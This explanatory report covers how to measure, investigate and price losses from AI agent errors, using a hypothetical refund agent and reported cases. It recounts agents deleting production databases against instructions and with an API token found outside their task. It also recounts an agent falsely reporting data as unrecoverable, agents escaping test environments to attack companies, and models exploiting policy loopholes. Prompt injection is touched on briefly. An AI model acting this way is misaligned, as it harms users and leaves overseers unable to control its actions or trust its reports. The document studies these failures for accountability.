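# Measuring and pricing losses from AI agent errors

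## What counts as a loss from an AI agent, and who needs the figure

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. For example, a chatbot tells a customer what the refund policy is, whereas an agent looks up the order, applies the policy and sends the money. Current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Businesses use agents to serve customers, write and run code, edit databases, place orders and move funds.

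Some of an AI agent's actions are mistakes that cost somebody money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long report on insuring agents, collects several cases. In one, from 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database after an instruction to freeze all changes. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on pricing such losses, adds the destruction of a production database at a company called PocketOS. The figure for a loss like these depends on what would have happened otherwise, who bears the cost, and what the person asking wants to do with the answer.

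### How an agent's error differs from a crash, a hack and an employee's mistake

Agents often fail silently, as Trout and colleagues point out, because they keep running and appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. Ordinary software often fails visibly, as when a program stops or a page does not load. Business software is also typically deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output, and serves a bounded purpose. Agents take open-ended instructions and may handle two similar cases differently, so passing a test is weaker evidence of later behaviour than it is for business software.

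Most cyber insurance policies assume an attacker and a break-in, as in a typical hack. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, describes a case that doesn't fit this assumption well. A company gives an agent access to its network to fix security holes, and the agent exploits one of them on its own, moves through the company's systems and exposes sensitive data. The company has a loss, but nobody attacked it, and it had deliberately granted the agent's initial access. Prompt injection is harder to classify because an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent that reads them carries them out with its own valid permissions.

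The nearest comparison to an AI agent is an employee, who also acts with valid permissions and can also misread rules. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li imagines an agent that writes on behalf of an insurance claims adjuster, misreads a shared inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong claimant. A tired human could make the same mistake. But a clerk who misunderstands a rule gets only the cases on one desk wrong, while an agent may handle every case the firm has. The insurer Allianz argues in *AI Risk* that even a small error rate then becomes a large number of incidents in a short time. For example, an error rate of one in a thousand over 500,000 decisions means 500 errors.

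Unlike employees, all copies of an agent can also change at once, through a software update. The effect can reach well beyond one firm because, according to Trout and colleagues, three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply more than 80% of the business market for the underlying models. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, found that it had become sycophantic, and reversed the change a week later. Every product running on the updated model was exposed to the same shift. Insurers call the risk that one cause produces claims from many insured firms at once accumulation risk. Market share somewhat overstates this risk, since each provider maintains several families of models with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup from a competitor, though nobody knows how well those backups would work in a large failure.

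### An invented example: the refund agent

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to handle 500,000 refund requests a year, or about 1,370 a day. The retailer's written rule allows refunds after the normal return period "in exceptional circumstances" but does not define the phrase. The agent's supplier installs an update. Over the next nine days, before anyone notices, the agent grants 1,200 late refunds averaging $140 each, a total of $168,000.

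Each refund in those nine days was an ordinary payment that the agent had permission to make, and any one of them might pass for a generous reading of a vague rule. There was no crash or break-in. The pattern is visible only in the totals. At the usual pace, the retailer receives about 12,300 requests in nine days, so late refunds made up nearly one in ten requests.

The retailer paid out $168,000, but its loss may be a different amount. Some of those customers may have had a good reason for being late, such as a hospital stay, and would have received the money before the update too. Measuring the loss requires choosing a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the disputed action. Some customers also sent back goods that the retailer can sell again. Accountants call the loss before such recoveries the gross loss and the loss after them the net loss.

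The retailer could count the 1,200 refunds as a single loss event because they share one cause. If a tester had caught the faulty update before it triggered any refunds, the retailer would have had a near miss, an error that could have caused a loss but did not.

### Who the parties are, and whose loss it is

At least five parties have a stake in the retailer's $168,000. The model provider supplies the AI model. The agent vendor builds an agent on that model and sells it. Cursor, for example, sells a coding agent, and Harvey sells one for lawyers. The retailer is the deployer, the firm that uses the agent in its business. Its customers deal with the agent, usually without having chosen it, and an insurer may have promised to pay some of the cost. One company can fill two of these roles. For example, a bank that builds its own agent is both vendor and deployer.

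The list leaves out the agent because AI agents are not legal persons anywhere, as Li notes, and the law attributes their actions to the people or companies behind them. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a business may blame the system's developer, and the developer may answer that the business set the system up wrongly. The invented retailer could have the same dispute with its vendor, because the vendor supplied the update but the retailer wrote the vague rule.

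Insurers divide losses by who suffers them. A first-party loss is damage to the insured firm, for example to its data, operations or cash. A third-party loss is damage to somebody else for which the firm is liable. One action can cause both. When an agent deletes a production database, the cost of restoring it is a first-party loss to the deployer, and compensation to clients who could not use the service is a third-party loss.

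Whether a loss is first-party or third-party also depends on whose policy is in question. The retailer's overpaid refunds are a first-party loss to the retailer. If the retailer sues the vendor and wins, the same money becomes a third-party loss under the vendor's liability insurance. Anyone who adds up both firms' reports without correcting for this overlap will count the money twice.

### Frequency, severity and the terms of a policy

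Loss forecasts start from frequency, the number of loss events in a period, and severity, the cost of each event. Expected loss is the average loss per period. When frequency and severity are independent, it equals average frequency multiplied by average severity, so a firm that averages two events a year at $30,000 each has an expected loss of $60,000 a year. If the holiday season brings both more errors and more expensive ones, frequency and severity are not independent, and multiplying their averages may give too low a figure.

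Two firms with the same expected loss can face very different risks. Suppose one firm loses $100,000 every year, while another loses nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 million in the remaining one. Both average $100,000 a year, but only the second could go bankrupt from a single event. Rare, very large losses like this are called tail losses. A common measure of them is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. CVaR95 covers the worst 5%. It is $100,000 for the first firm and $2 million for the second, because the second firm's worst five years in a hundred contain one loss of $10 million and four years with no loss.

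An insurance policy splits each loss between the firm and the insurer. The deductible is the part that the firm pays first, and the limit is the most that the insurer will pay. If S is the loss, D the deductible and C the limit, then

insurer's payment = min(max(S − D, 0), C).

If a firm loses $300,000 and its policy has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $200,000, the insurer pays $200,000. The firm pays the first $50,000 and the last $50,000, which is above the limit.

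The premium is the price of the policy, which the firm pays in advance. It normally exceeds the losses the insurer expects to pay, because it also has to cover running costs, profit and the capital the insurer holds in reserve for bad years. Trout and colleagues stress that, for the same expected loss, more variable losses require much more of this capital. The second firm above would therefore pay more than the first for full cover.

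### One incident, three different figures

An accountant, an insurer and a person assigning responsibility can all ask what the refund incident cost and properly get different answers.

The accountant needs to know how much money the firm lost. In the invented example, that figure starts at the $168,000 that left the retailer's account. It falls as goods come back into stock, and it would fall again if the vendor paid compensation. Harm to other people enters the accounts only when the firm has to pay for it.

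The insurer needs to know how much of the loss its contract covers, which Xu and colleagues call the claimable loss. In their model, this amount depends on the deductible, the limit and how firmly the evidence ties the loss to the agent's action. It also depends heavily on where the agent works. They write that the same AI model can be harmless in a test environment, costly when it moves a software company's live data, and catastrophic in a regulated financial process.

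The retailer's claimable loss could be anything from nothing to most of the $168,000. A policy that covers only liability to others would pay nothing, because the money was the retailer's own. The claim also depends on how the contract counts events. The average refund was $140, so if each refund were a separate loss, a deductible of even a few hundred dollars would eliminate nearly the whole claim. If the refunds were treated as one event, their total might exceed a much larger deductible. Many current policies neither mention nor exclude AI, so it is also uncertain whether they would pay at all.

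The third user is whoever assigns responsibility, such as a manager reviewing the vendor, a regulator or a court. This person wants to know how much harm the agent caused and to whom, including harm that never appears in the firm's accounts. In a reversed version of the invented example, the update makes the agent wrongly refuse to pay 1,200 customers who were each owed $140. The customers lose $168,000 in total, but the retailer's accounts show no loss because it has kept the money it owed them. The retailer can claim from an insurer only if customers demand their money and it incurs costs in dealing with them, and many people will not pursue $140.

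An error can also cost a company money while harming few customers. In the original version, shoppers received the $168,000 that the retailer lost. The retailer's accountant should record all of it as a loss, but a regulator looking for injured customers would find few.

An error that causes no financial loss can still matter a great deal for responsibility. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that some of their agents had escaped controlled test environments and carried out cyberattacks on companies without direct human instruction. Carrier Management reported no known damage, so a record of losses would contain little about these events, but anyone judging whether the three developers had taken enough care would want every detail.

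### Why good figures are scarce

Insurers normally learn what a risk costs from closed claims, meaning claims they have investigated and settled. Xu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no such history yet exists for AI agents, so they used 31 public cases to set the scale of their dollar figures. They warn readers to treat the results as a comparison of pricing methods, because the amounts are too uncertain to use as insurance rates.

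Claims that involve AI more broadly do exist, but insurers often file them under other names. Martin Hinton, a trade journalist, summarised a November 2026 report from Allianz's commercial insurance arm in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026). He reports that AI would not make the top 20 causes of loss in current claims data, that many AI losses are filed under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track them. Allianz sells insurance and has a commercial reason to call the visible losses "just the tip of the iceberg", but the filing problem is real. The large claims that Allianz identifies also provide little evidence about agents. Its press release, which the news site LiveNews.co.nz carried as *Allianz* (2026), gives as examples accidents blamed on vehicle safety systems and shareholder lawsuits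 over misleading statements about AI.

Public incident databases are a poor substitute as a source of loss figures. The best known is the AI Incident Database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that its definition of an incident includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. Both this database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, gather cases from news articles, and a series of overgenerous refunds is unlikely to make the news. Even for incidents that do, Trout and colleagues know of hardly any public database entry that gives an exact dollar cost, and many lawsuits that might have revealed the cost are settled privately.

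Company filings do not supply the missing loss figures. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that US-listed companies had disclosed to their regulator. The study had no data on costs, so where a company had disclosed nothing relevant, it could not show whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had left the cost out.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) observes that the firms that build and use the agents hold the most detailed records. The hypothetical retailer could find its 1,200 refunds in its payment system within an afternoon but would have little reason to publish them. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but Trout and colleagues expect that only regulators will see much of that data.

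## Reconstructing what the agent did and which step failed

The retailer in the invented example knows that $168,000 left its account in nine days. Before it can claim any of that money from an insurer or its vendor, it has to establish what the agent did and which of several possible faults led to the payments. Trout and colleagues describe how such an investigation could work, modeled on cyber insurance and aviation.

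### The order of work

The first step is to contain the damage, because the agent may still be running. Someone has to identify what is going wrong, cut the agent off from the systems it is damaging or return it to an earlier version, and fix the fault. The lawyers and public relations consultants whom cyber insurers send after a break-in cannot do this, so Trout and colleagues expect insurers to need specialist technical firms on call. The invented retailer could withdraw the agent's permission to pay late refunds and send those requests to staff, while ordinary refunds continue.

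Before repairing anything, the retailer should preserve the evidence by copying the traces (the recorded sequences of the agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results), exporting the agent's configuration and switching off automatic deletion. Engineers who reinstall the earlier version may overwrite the settings that produced the refunds, and logging services often delete old entries on a schedule.

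Investigators next build a timeline by combining the traces with records that the agent does not write, such as the payment system's log and the vendor's release notes. The traces of the invented agent would show 1,200 separate decisions, each with its own reasons. Investigators would need the release notes to see that the decisions changed on the day of the update.

Once investigators have a timeline, they can look for the step that failed. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026), a test of whether agents' logs are good enough for this purpose, distinguishes a failure's origin from its activation, its first visible deviation, its later symptoms and its final result. For the retailer, the origin is the update and the activation is the first late request to reach the updated agent. The first visible deviation might be a line in a trace where the agent treats a busy week at work as an exceptional circumstance.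 The payment is only a symptom, and an investigator who traces the failure no further back will blame a payment tool that worked correctly.

Organisational causes come last, but Trout and colleagues consider them as important as the technical ones. They propose that investigators ask whether the firm used the agent for a job it was not designed to do, ignored warnings from testing, or lacked a working way for staff to step in. In the invented example, investigators should ask why the retailer never defined "exceptional circumstances" and why nobody looked at the totals for nine days. Firms have a reason to avoid these questions, because written answers can become evidence of negligence.

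### The records an investigation needs

Each kind of record answers a question that the others cannot.

| Record | What nobody can show without it |
|---|---|
| Instructions and user messages | Whether the agent broke a rule or never received it |
| Tool calls and their results, with times | What the agent did, as opposed to what it reported doing; whether a tool gave it wrong information |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |
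| Agent configuration, including the tools on offer | Whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it |
| Permissions and access tokens | Why other systems accepted the agent's commands, and who gave it that power |
| Human approvals | Whether a person saw the action and agreed to it |
| Outside content, as the agent read it | Whether hidden instructions in an email or web page diverted the agent |
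| State of the data before and after | How much the agent changed, and from what starting point to rerun it |

Outside content is the hardest of these to recover later. As Trout and colleagues point out, a web page that diverted an agent is outside the firm's control and may have changed or disappeared by the time anyone investigates. The agent therefore has to save the text it read, not just a link to it.

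Fuller records also improve diagnosis. TraceElephant, a set of test cases, stores the input the agent saw, the model's output and any exchange with a tool for every action. According to *ReCast* (2026), it also includes the task instruction, the agent's configuration and the design of the whole system. *TelemetrySuffBench* reports that full traces of this kind improved failure identification by up to 76.5% over partial traces that held only the agents' outputs.

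The EU's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12 obliges providers to build in automatic logging of events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Articles 19 and 26 oblige providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An agent that handles shop refunds or edits code will usually fall outside both groups, so its deployer has to get good records through a contract with the vendor.

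### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customers. According to the AI Incident Database, its production database, the live database its customers depended on, was deleted on Friday 24 April 2026. In the dispute that followed, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day, and the hosting company, Railway, published its reply on Tuesday 28 April.

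The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a mismatch between login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an online service, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single command. Nine seconds later, the production database and apparently its backups were gone.

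Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

Crane later announced that the data had been recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), an ABC News report, dates the announcement to Sunday, while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a message from him dated Monday 27 April. Time zones could explain the difference. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said publicly that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. That leaves about two days to account for, and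 Crane's own post is confusing on this point because he quotes an early reply from the chief executive but later complains that the chief executive has not responded publicly. An investigator would need the messages themselves, with their times, because news reports are a poor substitute. Leib's report, for example, calls Cursor a Railway product, a mistake that would send a claim to the wrong company.

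The two companies disagree about the access token. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, and Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict it, so that every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists narrower tokens that work only in one workspace or one project. Abdelwahab writes that this token had access to the entire account, though he concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. The narrower tokens are mostly limited in where they work rather than in which commands they allow, so one for PocketOS's live project might still have allowed the deletion, though one for the test environment would not have. Railway's log of the token's creation and a copy of the screen that PocketOS saw would resolve much of the disagreement.

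Crane was wrong to think the backups were gone, but understandably so, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups and his screen showed none. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site and that the agent's command had made the customer's backups look unavailable. PocketOS appeared on Saturday to have lost three months of bookings, but by Monday the loss was a weekend of normal service and a great deal of staff time. An insurer that had paid for the missing data on Saturday would have paid for data that still existed.

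Any of several changes would have prevented the damage. The agent could have asked before deleting. PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's reach. Railway could have delayed deletions made through its API, which programs use to send it commands, by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions made through its website and now does for both. Crane blames Cursor and Railway, while Abdelwahab emphasises that the agent bypassed protections by using an old route. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. A trace could show that none of these safeguards was in place, but how much of the loss each company should bear is a legal question.

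In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a database during a change freeze. That case was simpler because Replit supplied both the agent and the hosting to its user, the software investor Jason Lemkin, so there was no second company to blame. There, too, the first report of permanent loss was false. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it.

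### The agent's "confession"

Crane asked the agent to explain the PocketOS deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not read Railway's documentation and had broken the rules in its instructions. Crane presents this as an admission, "the agent on the record, in writing".

Parts of the reply are easy to check against a trace: whether anyone had asked for a deletion, whether the agent had opened the documentation, and what its instructions contained. The guess is harder to check, because a language model asked about a past action composes a plausible answer from the conversation so far, including any accusation in the question, without looking up a stored record of the computation behind the action. Reasoning text that the model produced before the deletion would be better evidence, because it could not have been written to fit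 the outcome, but it still would not be proof.

An experiment on a related task found that models' internal activity contains information about the failed step that their answers often miss. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, gave failed traces to seven small open models and asked which step had gone wrong. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to find the step. On short traces, one 7-billion-parameter model named the right step at most 14.3% of the time under three ways of asking, while a probe on the same model found it 47.6% of the time. The probes learned from labelled examples and the prompted models did not, which may account for some of the gap. The models were also judging other agents' mistakes rather than their own. Trout and colleagues doubt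 that investigators will be able to inspect the internals of commercial models soon, because the methods are immature and providers guard access.

### Asking a model to read the trace

Reading a long trace by hand is slow, so researchers have tried asking a language model which step caused the failure, a task they call automated failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) established the task with Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original accuracy at identifying that step as 25.5% on one set of traces and 8.8% on the other. Models in the 2025 study located the step more accurately when they read the trace piece by piece, because they had difficulty finding one detail in a long text.

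Newer models do much better. Zheng and colleagues tested five commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. The models found the step that failed in 43% to 52% of short traces, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. The samples were small. Scores on the long traces differ by multiples of 3.6 percentage points, which corresponds to only 28 test cases.

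*Who&When Pro* (2026) is far larger, and its labels do not depend on human judgment. It was built by replaying each run up to a chosen point and inserting one error, so the point where the failure began is known. *CatchBench* (2026) counts 12,326 such runs, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and covering text, images and video. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution scores on single-agent runs are already close to the maximum, so it tests its own method only on 1,750 text runs with several agents.

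Some of those high scores come from accidental clues. In one part of Who&When Pro, the agent stops writing out its reasoning after the error is inserted. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that picking the last step with any reasoning identifies the faulty step 99.7% of the time there. Models trained on these labels beat GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, by 41 points, but lost up to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step. Real incidents will not contain the same clue, so a high benchmark score does not show how well such a model would handle the refund agent's traces.

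Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that someone who only reads a finished transcript cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. They cite an earlier study of agent systems in which failures to check work were also frequent in successful runs. For the invented refund agent, skipping a check in all 1,200 cases would not show that the skipped check caused the errors if the agent also skipped it in thousands of correct refunds.

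### Replaying the run with one step changed

Replay tests a suspected cause by changing it and letting the agent continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model, which describes how each event causes the next. At step k, the agent has a state sₖ, which includes its instructions and everything that has happened so far. The agent's language model assigns probabilities to possible actions, and the agent takes one, aₖ. A tool then returns a result, oₖ. A scoring rule turns the whole run into an outcome between 0 and 1, for example 1 if a wrong refund went out and 0 if it did not.

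To test step k, Shah's software does the following:

1. Restore the state just before step k, keeping every earlier action as it was.
2. Draw a new action from the same model, with nothing else changed.
3. Let the agent run to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Compare the share of bad outcomes with what happened in the recorded run, and calculate a margin of error.

The software can also force a particular action, alter a tool's result, edit the agent's history or switch to a different model partway through.

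Rerunning the agent from an early step also redraws every later step, so a harmless early step can appear to matter because the agent gets another chance to avoid the real mistake. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new draw still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In an invented example, the refund agent wrongly pays a late request. It pays again in 40 of 100 runs restarted from reading the request, 42 of 100 restarted from judging the customer's excuse, and 99 of 100 restarted from the payment command. The judgement is the latest step at which a new draw often changes the outcome, so the investigator should look there.

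A single replay is weak evidence that a fix worked, because 58 of 100 reruns ended without a payment even under the old refund rule. If an engineer rewrites the rule, reruns the request once from the judgement step and sees no payment, the old rule might have given the same result. The engineer needs many runs of each version. If 42 of 100 runs lead to payment under the old rule and 10 of 100 under the new one, the difference is 32 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 43.

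For the 1,200 refunds made after the update, the retailer should rerun the requests with the earlier version of the agent. If the updated agent pays a particular late request in 92 of 100 runs, redrawing its steps will hardly ever change the outcome, and there may be no decisive step under Shah's rule. If the earlier version pays the same request in only 8 of 100 runs, the update explains most of the difference. This test is possible only if the vendor kept the earlier version and the model provider still offers the model it ran on.

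Some failures require two mistakes. In one of Shah's tests, a run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. Fresh runs therefore fail 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), while runs with both mistakes held in place always fail. The difference to divide between the two steps is 91 percentage points. Testing the steps separately assigns too much blame, because redrawing from the first step onward cuts failures by 91 points and redrawing only the second cuts them by 70, for a total of 161. Shah instead divides the 91 points using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each step adds over every order in which the steps could be held fixed. Each step should receive 45.5 points, and the software estimated 44 and 45. These tests used small artificial models with known answers, and the method does not yet cover real tools whose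 actions have lasting effects.

### Whether a replay matches the original run

A replay is informative only if it starts from the state the agent was actually in. Commercial models make this difficult because they can produce different outputs from the same input, even with the usual source of randomness turned off. Shah attributes this partly to providers processing many customers' requests together, and found that a model on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

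Restoring a saved copy of a system can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then ran a fixed sequence of actions from each, with no AI model involved. Copies restored from the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that position, every copy matched the original. The final outcomes were the same even when the runs differed, so someone who checked only outcomes would have missed the fault.

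Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a reporting standard to address this problem in November 2026. Under it, anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should rerun the agent from a saved state with only that thing changed, or use a method already validated against such reruns. They should also publish a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and the original. Of the work Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, Shah's method comes closest to the standard, but Shah reports no such rate. The standard is sensible but has no worked example yet, because neither of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's own measurements applies it in full.

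### How well models repair failed runs

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to test how well models investigate failed runs, in a setting close to the invented retailer's. An agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop, where it pays compensation, handles product recalls and records damaged stock. A program checks the result, and refunds must be correct to the cent. The researchers collected 62 failed runs with a median length of 59 steps and gave each to 13 models. Each model had to name one step and one replacement action, and the original agent then continued from that point five times.

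The researchers also ran a control, called a placebo, in which the agent repeated its original action at the same step and continued five times. The control mattered because 27.7% of continuations succeeded when the researchers restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything. Each model's score is its success rate minus that of the control. The highest score, for xAI's Grok 4.7, was 51.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 40 to 63. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

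One case shows how much the outcome can depend on a small difference in diagnosis. The agent had failed to send a customer a correct email about compensation. Nine models replaced the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five in the control. Another model changed the refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five in the control. Two models changed a much earlier step, and the agent then succeeded three times in five, compared with none in the control. This last result is weak evidence because, even if the correction had no effect, all three successes would occur in the corrected runs about one time in twelve.

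Individual diagnoses were not very stable either. When Canale and Soulis ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a second time on the same failures, it chose the same step in 74% of cases, and the measured effect on a single failure shifted by 21 points on average. They also kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried the task again, so the scores may be of little use for judging rare, one-off mistakes. A successful repair also does not necessarily reveal the original cause, because a later correction can make up for an earlier error.

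### Using the results in a claim

None of these methods is accurate enough to settle a disputed claim by itself. The commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested missed the failing step in about half of short traces and most long ones, and even at the best score in *ReplayRCA*, many failures still lack a reliable repair. A model's reading of a trace can help an investigator decide where to look first. A replay with many runs, a control and a measured match to the original is much stronger evidence, but its value depends on the kind of incident.

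The invented retailer is well placed to test the update because it has 1,200 similar requests on file and can simulate payments. If the old version of the agent still runs, the retailer can compare it with the new one across hundreds of cases without identifying a single faulty step in any of them. A difference between the two versions' results would be strong evidence that the update changed the agent's behaviour.

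PocketOS would find replay much harder. It would need a copy of the machine as it stood that Friday, the token in its old location, and a simulation of Railway's API from before the repair. It might then run the task hundreds of times without seeing another deletion, which would suggest that the action was rare but would not explain why it happened. But much of a claim for that incident would not depend on the explanation. Both companies agree that the agent sent the command, and Railway should have records of when it arrived and which token came with it.

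## Deciding whether the action was an error and what it cost

Running the old and new versions of the refund agent on the same requests can show that the update changed its decisions, but not that the new decisions were wrong, because the retailer never defined "exceptional circumstances". Before pricing the 1,200 refunds, someone has to decide what should have happened to those requests.

### Rules with more than one defensible answer

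Written policies often leave it unclear whether an action is allowed. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 gaps or ambiguities in the rules of τ²-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Under the airline's rules, for example, basic economy passengers cannot change their flights but can upgrade their cabin, and passengers in other cabins can change flights. The rules don't specify whether a basic economy passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight.

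The benchmark accepted only one answer per task. Three AI models succeeded in 37% of runs on the seven airline tasks that depended on such gaps, and in 51% on the others. The strongest model, GPT-5, had by far the largest difference, at 32 percentage points, which would be surprising if those tasks were simply harder. A revised version of the benchmark then applied the same clause in opposite ways to two tasks, allowing the upgrade trick in one and forbidding it in the other.

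*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) studied a case much closer to the invented retailer's, using 400 simulated return requests built around unclear points in Amazon's real return policy, such as what counts as "unused". Four models chose from outcomes that included a full refund, a partial refund, a replacement and a refusal. All four reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios. When the researchers repeated some scenarios, pairs of runs by the same model agreed between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. Two people who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially, so although newer models might be more consistent, they would not make the policy clear.

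Clearer policy wording sometimes helps. Anthropic, the developer of Claude Opus 4.5, found that the model stopped using the upgrade trick in the airline test once the policy explained that the aim was to prevent every way of changing a flight.

### Four ways to test for error

The simplest test is to compare the action with the literal rule, which works when the rule is exact. If the retailer had allowed late refunds for up to 30 days, a program could count every refund paid after day 30 as an error. The retailer's actual wording, "exceptional circumstances", is so vague that an investigator could accept almost any excuse.

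Another approach is to consider the rule's purpose. The retailer presumably doesn't want to penalise customers who could not return their goods in time, and that purpose would cover a hospital stay but not a busy week at work. But a rule can have several purposes. A marketing manager might want to keep regular customers happy and would pay some of them despite a weak excuse. Managers who have just lost $168,000 may also remember the purpose as narrower than they would have described it a month earlier.

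Past staff decisions are evidence of what the retailer accepted in practice. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes a firm's written policy from what the firm requires, and past decisions can reveal where the two differ. If staff had for years paid customers whose excuse was a busy week, the retailer could hardly call the same decision an error when an agent made it. But staff can be inconsistent, and the old requests may differ from the new ones, for example if customers learned that the retailer had become generous and started sending weaker excuses.

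In a blind review, several people who know the job judge each request without seeing the agent's decision or reasons. Cao applies a similar standard, treating a failed task as a policy loophole only if "a competent human agent could defensibly make the same decision". Reviewers should see only what the agent could have seen at the time. The retailer should also mix in requests that the agent refused and some from before the update, because reviewers who know that every request is a suspected mistake tend to find mistakes.

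For the refund agent, the most useful test is a blind review informed by past decisions. The reviewers would read a set of old cases and then judge whether staff would have paid each new one. If no old case is similar, they would have to rely on the purpose of the rule instead.

### Reporting disagreement among reviewers

Suppose three experienced employees of the invented retailer each review the same random sample of 200 of the 1,200 refunds. All three would have paid 48 of them, exactly two would have paid another 22, only one would have paid another 32, and none would have paid the remaining 98. A majority would therefore have paid 70, or 35%.

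Reporting only the 35% would hide the reviewers' disagreement over 54 refunds, more than a quarter of the sample. The retailer should publish all four counts. It can then call the 98 refunds clear errors and list the 54 as disputed. This is close to Cao's advice to accept several valid outcomes where a policy is unclear and to report those cases separately. A disputed refund may still have cost the retailer more than the staff's decision would have, but it is weak evidence that the agent malfunctioned.

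The report should also give a measure of agreement that allows for luck. A common one is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In the invented review, a pair of reviewers agrees on 82% of refund requests on average. The reviewers would pay about 37% of requests, and two people who each paid 37% at random would agree on about 54%. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.61.

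Real reviewers can be far less consistent. To check their automated scoring, Borkakoty and colleagues had people rate conversations on five-point scales. Pairs of raters gave the same score 23% of the time and came within one point of each other 72% of the time, but most of their kappa values were at or below zero. The raters then agreed on a score with an adjudicator's help, which is a reasonable way to get a single figure as long as the report also includes the original ratings.

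### Choosing the baseline

The reviewers decide by majority what staff would have paid, but that amount is only one possible baseline for measuring the loss. The table shows the loss under four baselines, using invented figures for the amount that would otherwise have been paid.

| What would have happened otherwise | Late refunds paid anyway | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| No action: nobody pays any of the 1,200 requests | $0 | $168,000 |
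| A competent employee decides (pays 35%) | $58,800 | $109,200 |
| The previous version of the agent decides (pays 40%) | $67,200 | $100,800 |
| An agent follows the rule exactly (pays 20% to 50%, depending on the reading) | $33,600 to $84,000 | $134,400 to $84,000 |

When nobody wanted the agent to do anything like what it did, the natural baseline is the agent doing nothing. For the PocketOS deletion, that means a weekend in which the database was not deleted. For the refund agent, that baseline would overstate the loss because the retailer would have paid some of these customers anyway.

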